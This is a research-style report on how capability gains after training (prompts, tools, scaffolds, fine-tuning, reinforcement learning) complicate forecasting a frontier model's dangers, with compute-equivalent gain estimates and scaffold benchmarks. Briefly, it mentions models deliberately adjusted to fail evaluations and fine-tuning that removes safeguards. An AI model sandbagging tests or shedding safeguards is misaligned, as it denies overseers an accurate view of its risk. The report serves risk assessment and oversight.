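# Allowing for Capability Gains After Training When Forecasting a Frontier AI Model's Dangers

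## Why can a model become more capable after it has been trained?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what current AI can do. Most are large language models, which take in text and produce text, including computer code and commands for other software. Training sets the model's weights, the large collection of numbers that determines how it responds to input. Even if the developer never changed the weights again, the model would still become more useful, and in some hands more dangerous, because people find better ways to use it. They word their requests better, connect it to a web browser, or write software that lets it work on a task for hours. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further.

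In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) call these techniques post-training enhancements, a term that covers anything that makes a model more capable without repeating the expensive first stage of training. They compare enhancements by compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training computation would have to grow to give the same improvement. These improvements are a problem for anyone who must decide before a training run starts whether the resulting model will be acceptably safe, because they have to judge a model that does not exist yet and uses of it that nobody has tried.

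### From pretraining to release

Training starts with pretraining, usually the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large body of data. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a compressor, which is equivalent to a predictor, and sees most other methods as ways to harness the resulting intelligence. Pretraining produces the base model, which developers judge by its pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen.

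A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may well respond to a question with more questions instead of an answer. Post-training, which is all later training of the base model, makes it usable. The developer may fine-tune the model, which means training it on a smaller set of chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things, and to be helpful, honest and harmless assistants. Kaplan adds that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but does not depend on post-training at all. In practice, the border between the stages is blurred. The Interconnects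 blog post *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* counts the high-quality data that developers feed in towards the end of pretraining as post-training too.

Release comes last and can be gradual. OpenAI released the model announced in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) to a limited set of organisations first, then to paying subscribers and outside programmers over the following days.

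People assess a model's capability at three points. Before training, they can only forecast it. Before release, evaluators can test the finished model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for instance, covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities, with tests for levels that OpenAI calls High and Critical. After release, people can see what users achieve with methods and patience that the evaluators may not have had.

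A benchmark score depends on the set-up used to test a model as well as on the model itself. The ARC Prize foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games. It reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software around the model, which lets the model carry notes forward. The same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness, according to Constantin (2026) in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. Anyone forecasting the score before training would have had to specify which harness they meant. The evaluation group Apollo Research handled this in its own forecast by giving separate figures for the best agents of the day and for agents with little elicitation, which is the effort to get a model to show the most it can do on a task.

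### The routes by which capability grows

The easiest way to make a trained model more capable is to change the prompt. Its answers improve when a user asks it to think "step by step" or puts a few solved examples before the question, even though its weights don't change.

Tools let a model do things it cannot do well alone, such as exact arithmetic or looking up a recent fact. WebGPT, one of the systems Davidson and colleagues reviewed, used a web browser to answer factual questions and cite its sources. The model needed fine-tuning to use the browser, which took roughly 0.01% of the original training computation.

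A scaffold, also called a harness, is software around a model that lets it act in steps, use tools, keep notes or call copies of itself. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an example of a scaffold improving a model's results. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on the puzzle games had surprised OpenAI's staff. The score tripled when they turned on two settings, one that retained the model's reasoning from earlier moves and one that compacted the record as it grew long. The model also solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had solved more than the first.

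Giving a model many attempts helps on tasks that need only one success. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at a simulated 32-step cyberattack, and Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* reports that the model completed all 32 steps in at least one attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A 10% chance per attempt therefore becomes about 65% over ten attempts. When success isn't obvious, as with a mathematical argument, somebody has to pick the right candidate. Davidson and colleagues describe a system in which a second model rates 100 candidate solutions and submits the best.

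Several of these gains come from increasing run-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering or acting. Davidson and colleagues estimate that thinking step by step uses about ten times as much computation per answer, because the model writes much more. A method called tree of thoughts uses about a hundred times as much. At each step, the model proposes several ways to continue, rates them and searches among them, as a chess program searches among moves.

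The remaining routes change the weights. Interconnects compares them to the aerodynamic work that Formula 1 teams do during a season, which often improves a car more than the change from one chassis to the next. Its example of further training is OLMoE Instruct, an open model whose average score on a set of evaluations rose from 35 to 48 between two versions, although most of the pretraining was unchanged. It is disputed how far such training reveals ability already in the base model and how far it creates new ability.

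Reinforcement learning can make a model more capable after pretraining, as two OpenAI models illustrate. According to figures from Kaplan relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss but score 127 and 142.5, respectively, on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. The extra training explains only part of the difference, because o1 also uses more run-time compute to write out long reasoning before it answers. Still, the pattern seems broad. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from OpenAI's loss figures that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, and that pretraining improved again only afterwards.

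### Planned, missed and later gains

Talk of "gains after training" often lumps together things that a forecaster needs to keep apart.

Planned post-training is part of making the product. A developer about to pretrain a model already plans to fine-tune it and apply reinforcement learning, has set aside compute for both, and knows what similar steps did for its last model. Planned post-training can also include follow-up versions. Interconnects quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that most of the improvements in Claude 3.6 and 3.7 came in the post-training phase. A developer that expects to release such updates on the same base model knows of them in advance, at least in outline.

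Missed capability, by contrast, is capability that the model already had on the day of the test and that evaluators failed to bring out, though existing methods could have done so. The puzzle scores of GPT-5.6 Sol are an example. The elicitation gap is the difference between the capability a test found and the capability a given actor could get from the same model. It can come from too little time or too little access. The forum post *claude 3 5 sonnet* suggests that the UK institute had only shallow access to that model, and that users with far more time might well bring out dangerous capabilities that such an evaluator could not. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) mentions another cause, that someone may have deliberately adjusted the model to fail the tests.

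Even diligent evaluators cannot test a model with techniques that nobody has invented yet. For example, OpenAI presented GPT-3 in 2020, but researchers did not publish step-by-step prompting until 2022. Google DeepMind's paper warns that such a discovery can show in hindsight that a developer released a model without sufficient safeguards.

Only planned post-training belongs in the central forecast, the best single estimate of what the model will be able to do at release. The developer controls how much post-training to do and when, and can extrapolate from its own records. Leaving it out would mean forecasting a base model that hardly anyone will use. Capability that testing has missed cannot be included in the same way, because its size depends on how hard future evaluators try, and better testing can shrink it. Later techniques have no set schedule or budget, and people will find more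 of them the longer the model stays available. Missed capability and later techniques each need an allowance on top of the forecast. It is better to keep these allowances separate, because more testing reduces the one for missed capability but does little to the one for later techniques.

Researchers have kept finding new techniques for years, so an estimate of what users will get from a model two years after release should include the average gain from them. That average belongs in the allowance for later gains, together with some room for a worse than average outcome. If it were mixed into the release-day figure, evaluators could not check that figure by testing the finished model. The forecast could also count the same gain twice, because it starts from the scores of earlier models, which already reflect the post-training and scaffolds that their developers used.

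### Who can apply each route

The developer can use every route to greater capability, including reinforcement learning on a scale that few others could afford. It can also retest the improved model before anyone else has access to it.

Customers who reach the model through an interface can write prompts, connect tools, build scaffolds, make many attempts and use as much run-time compute as the developer will sell them. They can fine-tune the model only if the developer offers that as a service. These changes can be quick. In OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, one customer described putting the model into the harness of Devin, a software-writing agent, on launch day. But the developer still holds the weights, so it can watch for misuse and withdraw access.

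Anyone who can download a model's weights can do everything a customer can and can also train the model further, and no one can recall it. Cost is a weak barrier to this training. Davidson and colleagues found that the fine-tuning behind an enhancement typically took less than 1% of the pretraining computation, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They cite an estimate of about $50 million for the computation that trained GPT-4, of which 0.01% is $5,000. Fine-tuning can also easily remove a model's safeguards, according to Google DeepMind's paper, so an evaluator who wants an upper bound on the risk has to test a version with no safeguards that suppress the capability.

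Someone who steals a model's weights has the same technical freedom as someone who downloads them. But theft can put weights into circulation that the developer meant to keep behind an interface or never meant to release, perhaps without the developer noticing. A forecast that considers only paying customers therefore assumes that the developer's security will prevent theft. Some thieves, such as a state intelligence service, might also have the computing power for serious further training, which most people who download a model do not.

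### Thresholds and safety cases

A dangerous capability is an ability that someone could use to cause severe harm, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon or carrying out cyberattacks without human help. A capability threshold is a level of such an ability at which a rule or policy requires stronger protections or a halt. Google DeepMind's paper sets the threshold where access to the model would significantly increase an actor's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers with published safety frameworks specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. Evaluators cannot ask an amateur to build a weapon, so they use substitutes, such as questions about synthesising a pathogen, and infer from the results how close the model is to the threshold.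 The margin is the distance that a decision-maker requires between the forecast or measured capability and the threshold.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides it into objectives the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. For current models, developers can make an inability argument, which holds that the model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe because it failed the dangerous tasks. A safety case made before training must use a forecast instead, because there are no test results for the new model. Later gains can undermine an inability argument, because a model that could not do a task with last year's scaffold may be able to do it with this year's. They also affect the scope,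 which must specify how long the case holds and who might have the weights during that time.

Several proposals would have an outside body read such a safety case. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a path in which companies at first only notify the government of planned training runs, later submit a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually perhaps need approval, as is required for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for legislation with risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. Google's framework lists capability improvements after the risk assessment among the factors that a safety case could consider. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) supports that process but argues that the company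 should make the case before it develops the model.

A regulator has practical reasons to ask about later gains, since a model it approves may stay in use for years and can't be recalled once the developer publishes the weights. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer" for this reason, with protections that start at a capability level below the one known to be hazardous. Checks during training would help only in part. Under the scheme in *Certified Safe* (2024), the applicant projects the model's capabilities before training, and the regulator compares the partly trained model with that projection. If the model is far ahead, the regulator raises security requirements or even pauses the run. This comparison can detect unexpected capabilities during training, but not gains from a scaffold that a customer writes a year after release. For those gains, the regulator depends on what the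 applicant allowed for at the start.

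## How can different gains be put on one scale?

Suppose a calculator raises a model's score on arithmetic questions by ten percentage points, and a scaffold lets it finish twice as many programming tasks. Nobody can tell from these two figures which improvement is larger, because ten points may come easily on one benchmark and take years of work on another. A forecaster who wants a single allowance for later gains needs a common unit, which is usually training compute. Developers know roughly how much they use, and using more has made models better at a very wide range of tasks.

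### The compute-equivalent gain, step by step

Davidson and colleagues calculate the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of an enhancement in four steps:

1. Measure the performance *p* of a model trained with compute *C*, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance *p*∗ of a model trained with the same compute *C*, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* that a model without the enhancement would need to reach *p*∗.
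4. Divide the two: CEG = *C′*/*C*.

Compute is measured in floating-point operations, which are arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. If a model trained with 10²³ operations and given a new prompt does as well as an ordinary model trained with 5 × 10²³, the prompt has a gain of 5. The definition assumes compute-optimal training, in which the developer divides compute between model size and training text for the best performance. Otherwise *C* is not the least compute that reaches *p*, which distorts the ratio.

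Step 3 is the hard one because hardly anyone will train a larger model just to find *C′*. Davidson and colleagues often settle for a lower bound, which they get by finding a small model that, with the enhancement, beats a larger model without it. The larger model fell short of *p*∗, so the true gain must exceed the ratio of the two models' training compute. When they have results for at least three sizes of ordinary model, they can also fit a curve of performance against compute and extend it to *p*∗.

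Toolformer shows how the lower bound works. Its developers started with a model of about six billion parameters, which had taken about 1.5 × 10²² operations to train, and fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translation system and a question-answering system. On benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, Toolformer beat GPT-3, which had no tools and took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train. That is about 20.7 times as many operations, so the gain is above 20.

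The result depends heavily on the task. On another set of questions, the largest model that Toolformer beat had used only seven times Toolformer's training compute, so the bound there is 7. In translation, Toolformer showed no significant improvement, even though it could call a translation tool. GPT-3 also comes from a different model family than Toolformer's base model, so some of the difference between them may come from training data or design. Two of the survey's 13 estimates have this problem.

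### The 2023 survey

Davidson and colleagues published these estimates in December 2023, and later work on compute-equivalent gains builds on them. They calculated each technique's gain from the scores in one published paper, usually the one that introduced the technique, and ran no experiments of their own. The models in those papers are now several generations old. The survey sorts enhancements into five categories: tools, prompting, scaffolding, solution choice (producing several candidate answers and picking one) and data (producing better material for fine-tuning). The table gives a selection of its estimates.

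| Enhancement | Category | Estimated gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
| WebGPT, which uses a web browser | Tools | Over 13 on answering questions | About 0.01% | 1 |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Prompting | Over 26 on one set of language tasks, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 |
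| Step-by-step reasoning | Prompting | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| LATS, an agent that searches among possible actions | Scaffolding | Over 10 on short programming tasks | None | About 80 |
| A second model that rates 100 solutions | Solution choice | Over 26 on maths problems | About 0.05% | 200 |
| AlphaCode's methods for selecting programs | Solution choice | About 6 on programming problems | About 0.45% | Under 2 |
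| Minerva's cleaned scientific texts | Data | About 5 on science benchmarks, over 67 on maths | About 10% | 1 |
| Orca, a small model taught by a larger one | Data | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | 1 |

Most of the gains exceed 5, and some exceed 20. In a shorter summary of the survey, Davidson and colleagues put the typical gain at 5 to 30 on relevant benchmarks. Techniques with higher gains tended to need more compute, either once for fine-tuning or every time the model answered.

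The survey's finding that fine-tuning usually takes under 1% of training compute is partly out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of total training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now rely on synthetic data and on post-training for reasoning, which can use significant compute. The survey's figures still apply to adjusting a finished model with little compute, but they would badly understate the compute a frontier developer now uses for reinforcement learning.

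A gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make an enhancement as useful overall as five times the training compute, because more training improves a model at most things, whereas a calculator helps with arithmetic. The difference matters when regulators use this unit. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) suggests that they could express a buffer for unknown later enhancements in "equivalent pre-training compute", which suits rules that already count training compute. It also says that enhancements are unlikely to let a model match others pretrained with orders of magnitude more compute. That judgement is about general capability, so the survey's higher figures for particular skills do not refute it, but it predates the reasoning models that appeared from late 2024.

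### Where the measure breaks down

A high gain can mean that the enhancement is good, or that extra training does little to raise scores on that benchmark. If performance barely rises with compute, a modest improvement corresponds to an enormous *C′*. In extreme cases, the figure is meaningless. When Davidson and colleagues tried to estimate the gain from step-by-step reasoning on Aqua, a set of algebra problems, they got 0.05, which would mean the technique had made the model far worse. In fact, it raised the score of a model with 175 billion parameters by more than ten points. The estimate was so low because, without the technique, that model had scored lower than one with 52 billion parameters.

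The choice of baseline matters in another way. In one study, a language model wrote its own programming puzzles and then trained on the solutions that worked, which produced a gain above 22. The baseline was a model with no fine-tuning for programming. The gain would have been smaller against a model with some ordinary fine-tuning.

Poorly balanced training also inflates the figures. The estimate of 9 for step-by-step reasoning comes from PaLM, a Google model family in which every size trained on the same 780 billion tokens (pieces of words). That was too little text for the largest version, with 540 billion parameters, so it was weak for its training compute and easier for a smaller model with a better prompt to beat. Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with newer models that they expected to be better balanced. On the seven benchmarks other than Aqua, the gain fell to between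 1.2 and 2. Part of the fall came from the tasks, which involved less mathematics and symbol manipulation, where step-by-step reasoning helps most. Still, a forecaster who treated 9 as a general property of the technique would have greatly overestimated the gain on these benchmarks.

Researchers introducing a technique also have a reason to publish results from the benchmarks where it does best, and to compare it with a larger model when that comparison is flattering. The survey's rule adds to this selection, because it generally keeps the highest gain among the qualifying pairs of models in each benchmark. This is reasonable for a single model size, since the highest lower bound is the most informative one. But when the pairs involve models of different sizes, the rule picks the size at which the enhancement worked best.

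Many enhancements work better on larger models. Small versions of Toolformer, for instance, struggled to learn to use their tools. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the gain as a function of compute rather than as one number. The researchers trained small models of two designs, the transformer, on which today's language models are based, and the older LSTM. To reach an easy level of prediction accuracy, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. At a harder level it needed 29 times as much, and extrapolating to the amounts of compute in use in 2017 gives about 77 times. These are differences in pretraining, but the gain from a prompt or a scaffold may also change with model size. A gain measured on last year's model may therefore be too low or too high for the larger model that a developer is planning.

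For many agents, the gain can't be calculated. A language model without software around it can't run code, browse the web or store notes between steps, however much extra pretraining it gets, so *C′* does not exist. A figure could be calculated for LATS only because ordinary models can also write short programs. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent design with another instead, but they found little data for this. The gap is a problem for safety work because a cyberattack with dozens of steps is the sort of task that needs a scaffold.

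### How one enhancement can score 67 or a million

Minerva is the clearest example of how fragile these numbers can be. Its developers fine-tuned PaLM on scientific papers, which they had cleaned without losing the mathematical notation. They also used majority voting, in which the model solves each problem many times and submits the most common answer.

On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM, which had used 67 times as much training compute, so the gain from fine-tuning alone is above 67. Davidson and colleagues also fitted a straight line to PaLM's scores against the logarithm of compute. Extending this line gives a gain of 1,700 for fine-tuning alone and 1.2 million for fine-tuning with majority voting. On OCWCourses, a benchmark of university-level problems, the same method gives gains of 67 and 2,400. The survey's summary table lists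 the combined gain as "over 2000" for both benchmarks, apparently based on the lower combined estimate of 2,400.

The fitted figures vary so much because the calculation turns a difference in score into an exponent. If scores rise by three points for every tenfold increase in compute, and an enhancement adds nine points, the gain is 10³, or 1,000. If the true slope is two points per tenfold increase, the same nine points give 10^4.5, or about 32,000. An error of one point in the slope therefore changes the answer by a factor of about 30, and a line fitted to three model sizes can easily be off by that much. Davidson and colleagues call some of the results implausibly high and take them as a sign that the straight line does not describe how performance scales.

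On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the estimate is much steadier. The middle-sized Minerva scored slightly below the largest PaLM, which puts the gain from fine-tuning below 9, and the fitted line gives 5. PaLM's own scores extend past the level the line has to reach, so the estimate doesn't need a long extrapolation. A gain of 5 or 10 within the range of trained models is far more trustworthy than a gain of thousands outside it.

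### Why gains do not simply multiply

Davidson and colleagues suspected that the combined gain from several enhancements on one task falls far below the product of their separate gains. If each gain were a true multiple of training compute, multiplying Toolformer's 20, the 26 from solved examples, the 9 from step-by-step reasoning and the 26 from rating candidate solutions would give more than 120,000, a total they did not expect in practice. Enhancements often correct the same mistakes. A model that reasons step by step makes fewer arithmetic errors, which leaves fewer for a calculator to prevent or a second model to catch.

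They lacked the data to test this, because few papers reported results for enhancements both separately and together. Yet the highest figure in their summary table, a gain above 3,900, comes from multiplying two gains. It is for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, and combines a gain above 30 from fine-tuning on human examples with one above 130 from reinforcement learning. Both were calculated from how often human judges preferred the model's answers, which is what the reinforcement learning was meant to improve. On many standard language benchmarks, InstructGPT was no better than GPT-3.

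Gundlach and colleagues later ran the missing kind of experiment for pretraining. They measured the gain from changing each component of a small model separately, then tested the changes together. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold total gain, but the measured total was 7.9-fold. On a logarithmic scale, which is the relevant scale for converting gains into time, the measured gain was about two-thirds of the predicted gain. Forecasters should not apply that fraction directly to prompts and scaffolds, but they should test the whole package of enhancements together wherever possible, because the product of separate gains may well be too high.

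### Controlled estimates since 2023

Davidson and colleagues called for controlled experiments, with models from one family, compute-optimal training and benchmarks chosen in advance. Two of the newer studies come closer to this, but they are about pretraining. Most of the individual changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave a gain below 2, which is small compared with the survey's figures. Their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters.

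Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. With a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data gave a gain of 12.0, and better recipes over the same period gave 3.7. They had to judge the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because comparing prediction error would have been unfair to models trained on different text. The choice of benchmarks added noise, which they tried to reduce with repeated runs. Neither study measured prompts, tools or scaffolds, so the two studies improve the method but do not confirm or refute the survey's estimates.

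Reinforcement learning raises a different difficulty, because the original definition treats the enhancement as added to a model whose training compute is already fixed. Once reinforcement learning takes a sizeable share of the budget, it's no longer obvious what *C* should include. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) addresses this by fitting a joint scaling law, a formula that predicts performance after reinforcement learning from model size, the amount of pretraining text and the compute spent on reinforcement learning. Researchers can use the formula to compare training plans that nobody has carried out. For each model size and total budget, the study compared 400 ways of splitting the compute and found that the best share for reinforcement learning rises as the budget grows.

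Pretraining and reinforcement learning also interact. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, a base model with lower pretraining loss performs better, and one that has seen more text improves faster as reinforcement learning continues. Reinforcement learning contributes more directly to success on the first attempt, while the chance of at least one success in several attempts depends more on pretraining. The same reinforcement learning run could therefore have a large compute-equivalent gain for a user who gets one attempt and a smaller one for a user who gets a hundred.

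### Turning a gain into time

A gain in compute becomes easier to picture as a period of ordinary progress. The conversion uses effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, an enhancement is worth

*t* = log(CEG) / log(*g*) years.

If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a rate chosen only for illustration, a gain of 5 would be worth about 0.7 years and a gain of 20 about 1.3 years. A developer at the frontier would need that much ordinary progress to reach the same score without the enhancement. The second gain is four times the first but is worth less than twice as much time, because the time grows with the logarithm of the gain.

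The assumed growth rate matters a good deal. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about 6 a year, with a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50. Multiplying the two rates gives growth in effective compute of about 25 times a year, with a range from 4.1 to 205.

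| Assumed yearly growth in effective compute | Gain of 5 | Gain of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 times (more compute, no better algorithms) | 1.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 10 times (illustration) | 0.7 years | 1.3 years |
| 25 times (central estimates combined) | 0.5 years | 0.9 years |
| 205 times (high estimate for algorithms) | 0.3 years | 0.6 years |

An error in the gain itself can matter even more. At tenfold growth per year, step-by-step reasoning equals nearly a year of growth if its gain is 9, the survey's first estimate. If the gain is 1.4, a typical value in the second set of estimates, it equals less than two months.

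The growth rate also changes over time. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's published loss figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the research group METR. Since early 2026, loss has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 to 2025, so an improvement that used to take a year now takes about seven weeks. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, and other kinds of text may show a different pattern, but anyone still using the earlier pace to convert a gain into time could overstate the result several times over. Growth could also slow. Gundlach and colleagues argue that much of what looks like steady algorithmic progress may come from rising compute budgets, because some algorithms help only at large scale. If budgets stopped growing, much of that progress might stop too.

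Different developers have different trends as well. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread on the forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores on a broad capability index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, whereas Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Between those dates, a given gain would have equalled about half as much time as before at OpenAI, but the same amount as before at Anthropic. nostalgebraist suggests that both accelerations may reflect the arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. If so, the trend already contains a large gain from post-training, and a forecaster who uses it to convert another such gain into time will get years of progress with continuing enhancements, not years of pretraining alone.

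### Other units

Percentage points are the easiest unit to check, because evaluators measure them directly, but they are hard to compare. Davidson and colleagues estimate that an eight-point improvement on one maths benchmark equals about an eightfold increase in training compute. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, they take 15 points to equal a tenfold increase, so eight points there would equal only about a 3.4-fold increase. Even within one benchmark, a rise from 98% to 99% halves a model's errors, while a rise from 50% to 51% cuts them by only 2%.

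A capability index tries to remove this problem by combining many benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fitted one to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their model assumes that a score follows an S-shaped curve, which depends on the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year. Capability on this index rises with the logarithm of training compute, and a gain in compute converts into index units as follows:

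change in index = 0.168 × ln(CEG).

A gain of 5 is therefore worth 0.27 units and a gain of 20 about 0.50. The formula can also convert a difference in scores into a gain. GPT-4o scored 1.77 and o1 scored 2.28, although the two have almost the same pretraining loss. The difference of 0.51 units corresponds to a gain of about 21, which includes the extra run-time compute that o1 uses to reason. This is more than an order of magnitude on an index covering many kinds of task, so at least one change after pretraining was both large and fairly general. However, the estimate is very uncertain because the factor 0.168 is an average over three generations of Meta's Llama models. The values for individual generations range from 0.12 to 0.20, which would put the gain anywhere from 13 to 70.

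An index can also hide the change that matters most for safety. A tool that helps only with designing pathogens would barely move an average over 38 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found that even among ordinary skills, Claude models did better than the index predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved images. Some of their scores came from outside sources that tested different models with different scaffolds, so the index partly reflects how hard each tester tried.

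A model's task time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, such as 50%, where length is the time people take to do the task. This unit suits agents because evaluators can compare two scaffolds directly, without asking how the model would perform with no scaffold. It is also easier to relate to a threat than a multiple of compute is. Ho and colleagues found that their index predicted the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well, with an *R*² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). Together, their two formulas imply that a fivefold compute gain would lengthen the horizon about 2.7 times, and a twentyfold gain about 6.4 times. Both estimates are rough because they depend on two uncertain fits. A horizon also depends on which tasks the evaluators chose and how skilled their human comparison group was, and a result for software tasks may not apply to laboratory work.

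Pretraining loss suits forecasts of a planned base model, and Pachocki proposes it, in the equivalent form of perplexity, as a shared measure for comparing developers. But it does not capture anything added after pretraining, and Kaplan reports a capability index for Anthropic's models alongside loss. A forecast made before training similarly needs loss to predict the base model and another unit for everything people add afterwards.

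## How much do prompts, tools and scaffolds add?

Researchers can measure what a scaffold adds by running one model on the same tasks with different software around it and comparing the scores. This avoids the guesswork about training compute that makes estimates of compute-equivalent gains fragile. However, agents' behavior varies between runs, so two runs of an identical set-up can differ by several points. Comparisons published since 2024 range from no detectable difference to 28 percentage points or more, and the choice of baseline explains much of that range.

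### METR's 2024 experiment

One of the first controlled measurements came from METR in March 2024, with models that are now long out of date. METR built agents from GPT-3.5 Turbo and several versions of GPT-4 and ran them on 195 tasks in 12 groups, including programming, repairing servers and answering hard questions with a web browser. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, and scores had stopped rising by that point.

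METR first kept a simple scaffold fixed and varied OpenAI's post-training. The GPT-4 base model completed 5% of the tasks (±2, a 95% confidence interval), and OpenAI's June 2023 version completed 30% (±6). METR gives the gain as 26 points. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent produced about the same gain.

METR then kept the June 2023 model and improved the software. It adopted OpenAI's format for tool calls, added tools for editing files, browsing and viewing images, and adjusted the prompts. In the most elaborate version, the model proposed eight actions at every step and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose one. Together, these changes raised the score from 30% to 38% (±6). The gain was not statistically significant, though if the two results are treated as independent, the true gain could be anywhere from nothing to about 16 points.

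METR listed reasons its results might overstate or understate the gains. It had kept some groups of tasks only after seeing an agent succeed at them, which may exaggerate the differences between agents, and it had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. But it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited service, and it left many obvious techniques untried. METR tentatively concluded that dramatic gains are hard to get from a model whose developer has already trained it competently to act as an agent, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

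### Commercial scaffolds against simple ones

Companies have since put far more work into scaffolds, especially for programming. In February 2026, METR tested whether two commercial scaffolds, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, would lengthen the time horizons it had measured with its own general-purpose ones. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a plain loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step and has copies of the model rate them.

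Neither commercial scaffold clearly outperformed the one it was compared with. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. The second result leans against Codex but is not statistically significant. METR had suspected that Claude Code needed more tokens, so it raised the budget from 8 million to 32 million per task, but the time horizon barely changed. The test may still be unfair to the commercial products, because their makers designed them for use with a person who checks in occasionally. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although no user was present.

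In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code and two open-source harnesses: OpenCode, a full product, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. They also reran the models with nothing changed, a control that most comparisons lack. On 45 hard bug-fixing tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Changing the model altered 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average across four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

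Some pairings did differ. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it didn't let the model continue a response that had hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks but by less than 2 points on the larger set. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks detects a real difference of 13 points only about half the time. Many gains that developers report from a single run over a few dozen tasks could therefore be noise, and real gains of that size could go unnoticed.

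*BankerToolBench* (2026) reports similar results outside programming. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each did investment-banking tasks in three open-source harnesses, with three runs in each. The choice of harness affected scores modestly and running time greatly, and no harness was best for both models.

### Where the gaps are wide

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found much larger differences. GAIA is a benchmark of questions that require browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. Starace preregistered the hypotheses and ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions, with three attempts at each. The baseline scaffold was ReAct. In the "team" scaffold, the model took turns as planner, actor and rater. In the "plan-first" scaffold, it wrote a complete plan and then carried it out.

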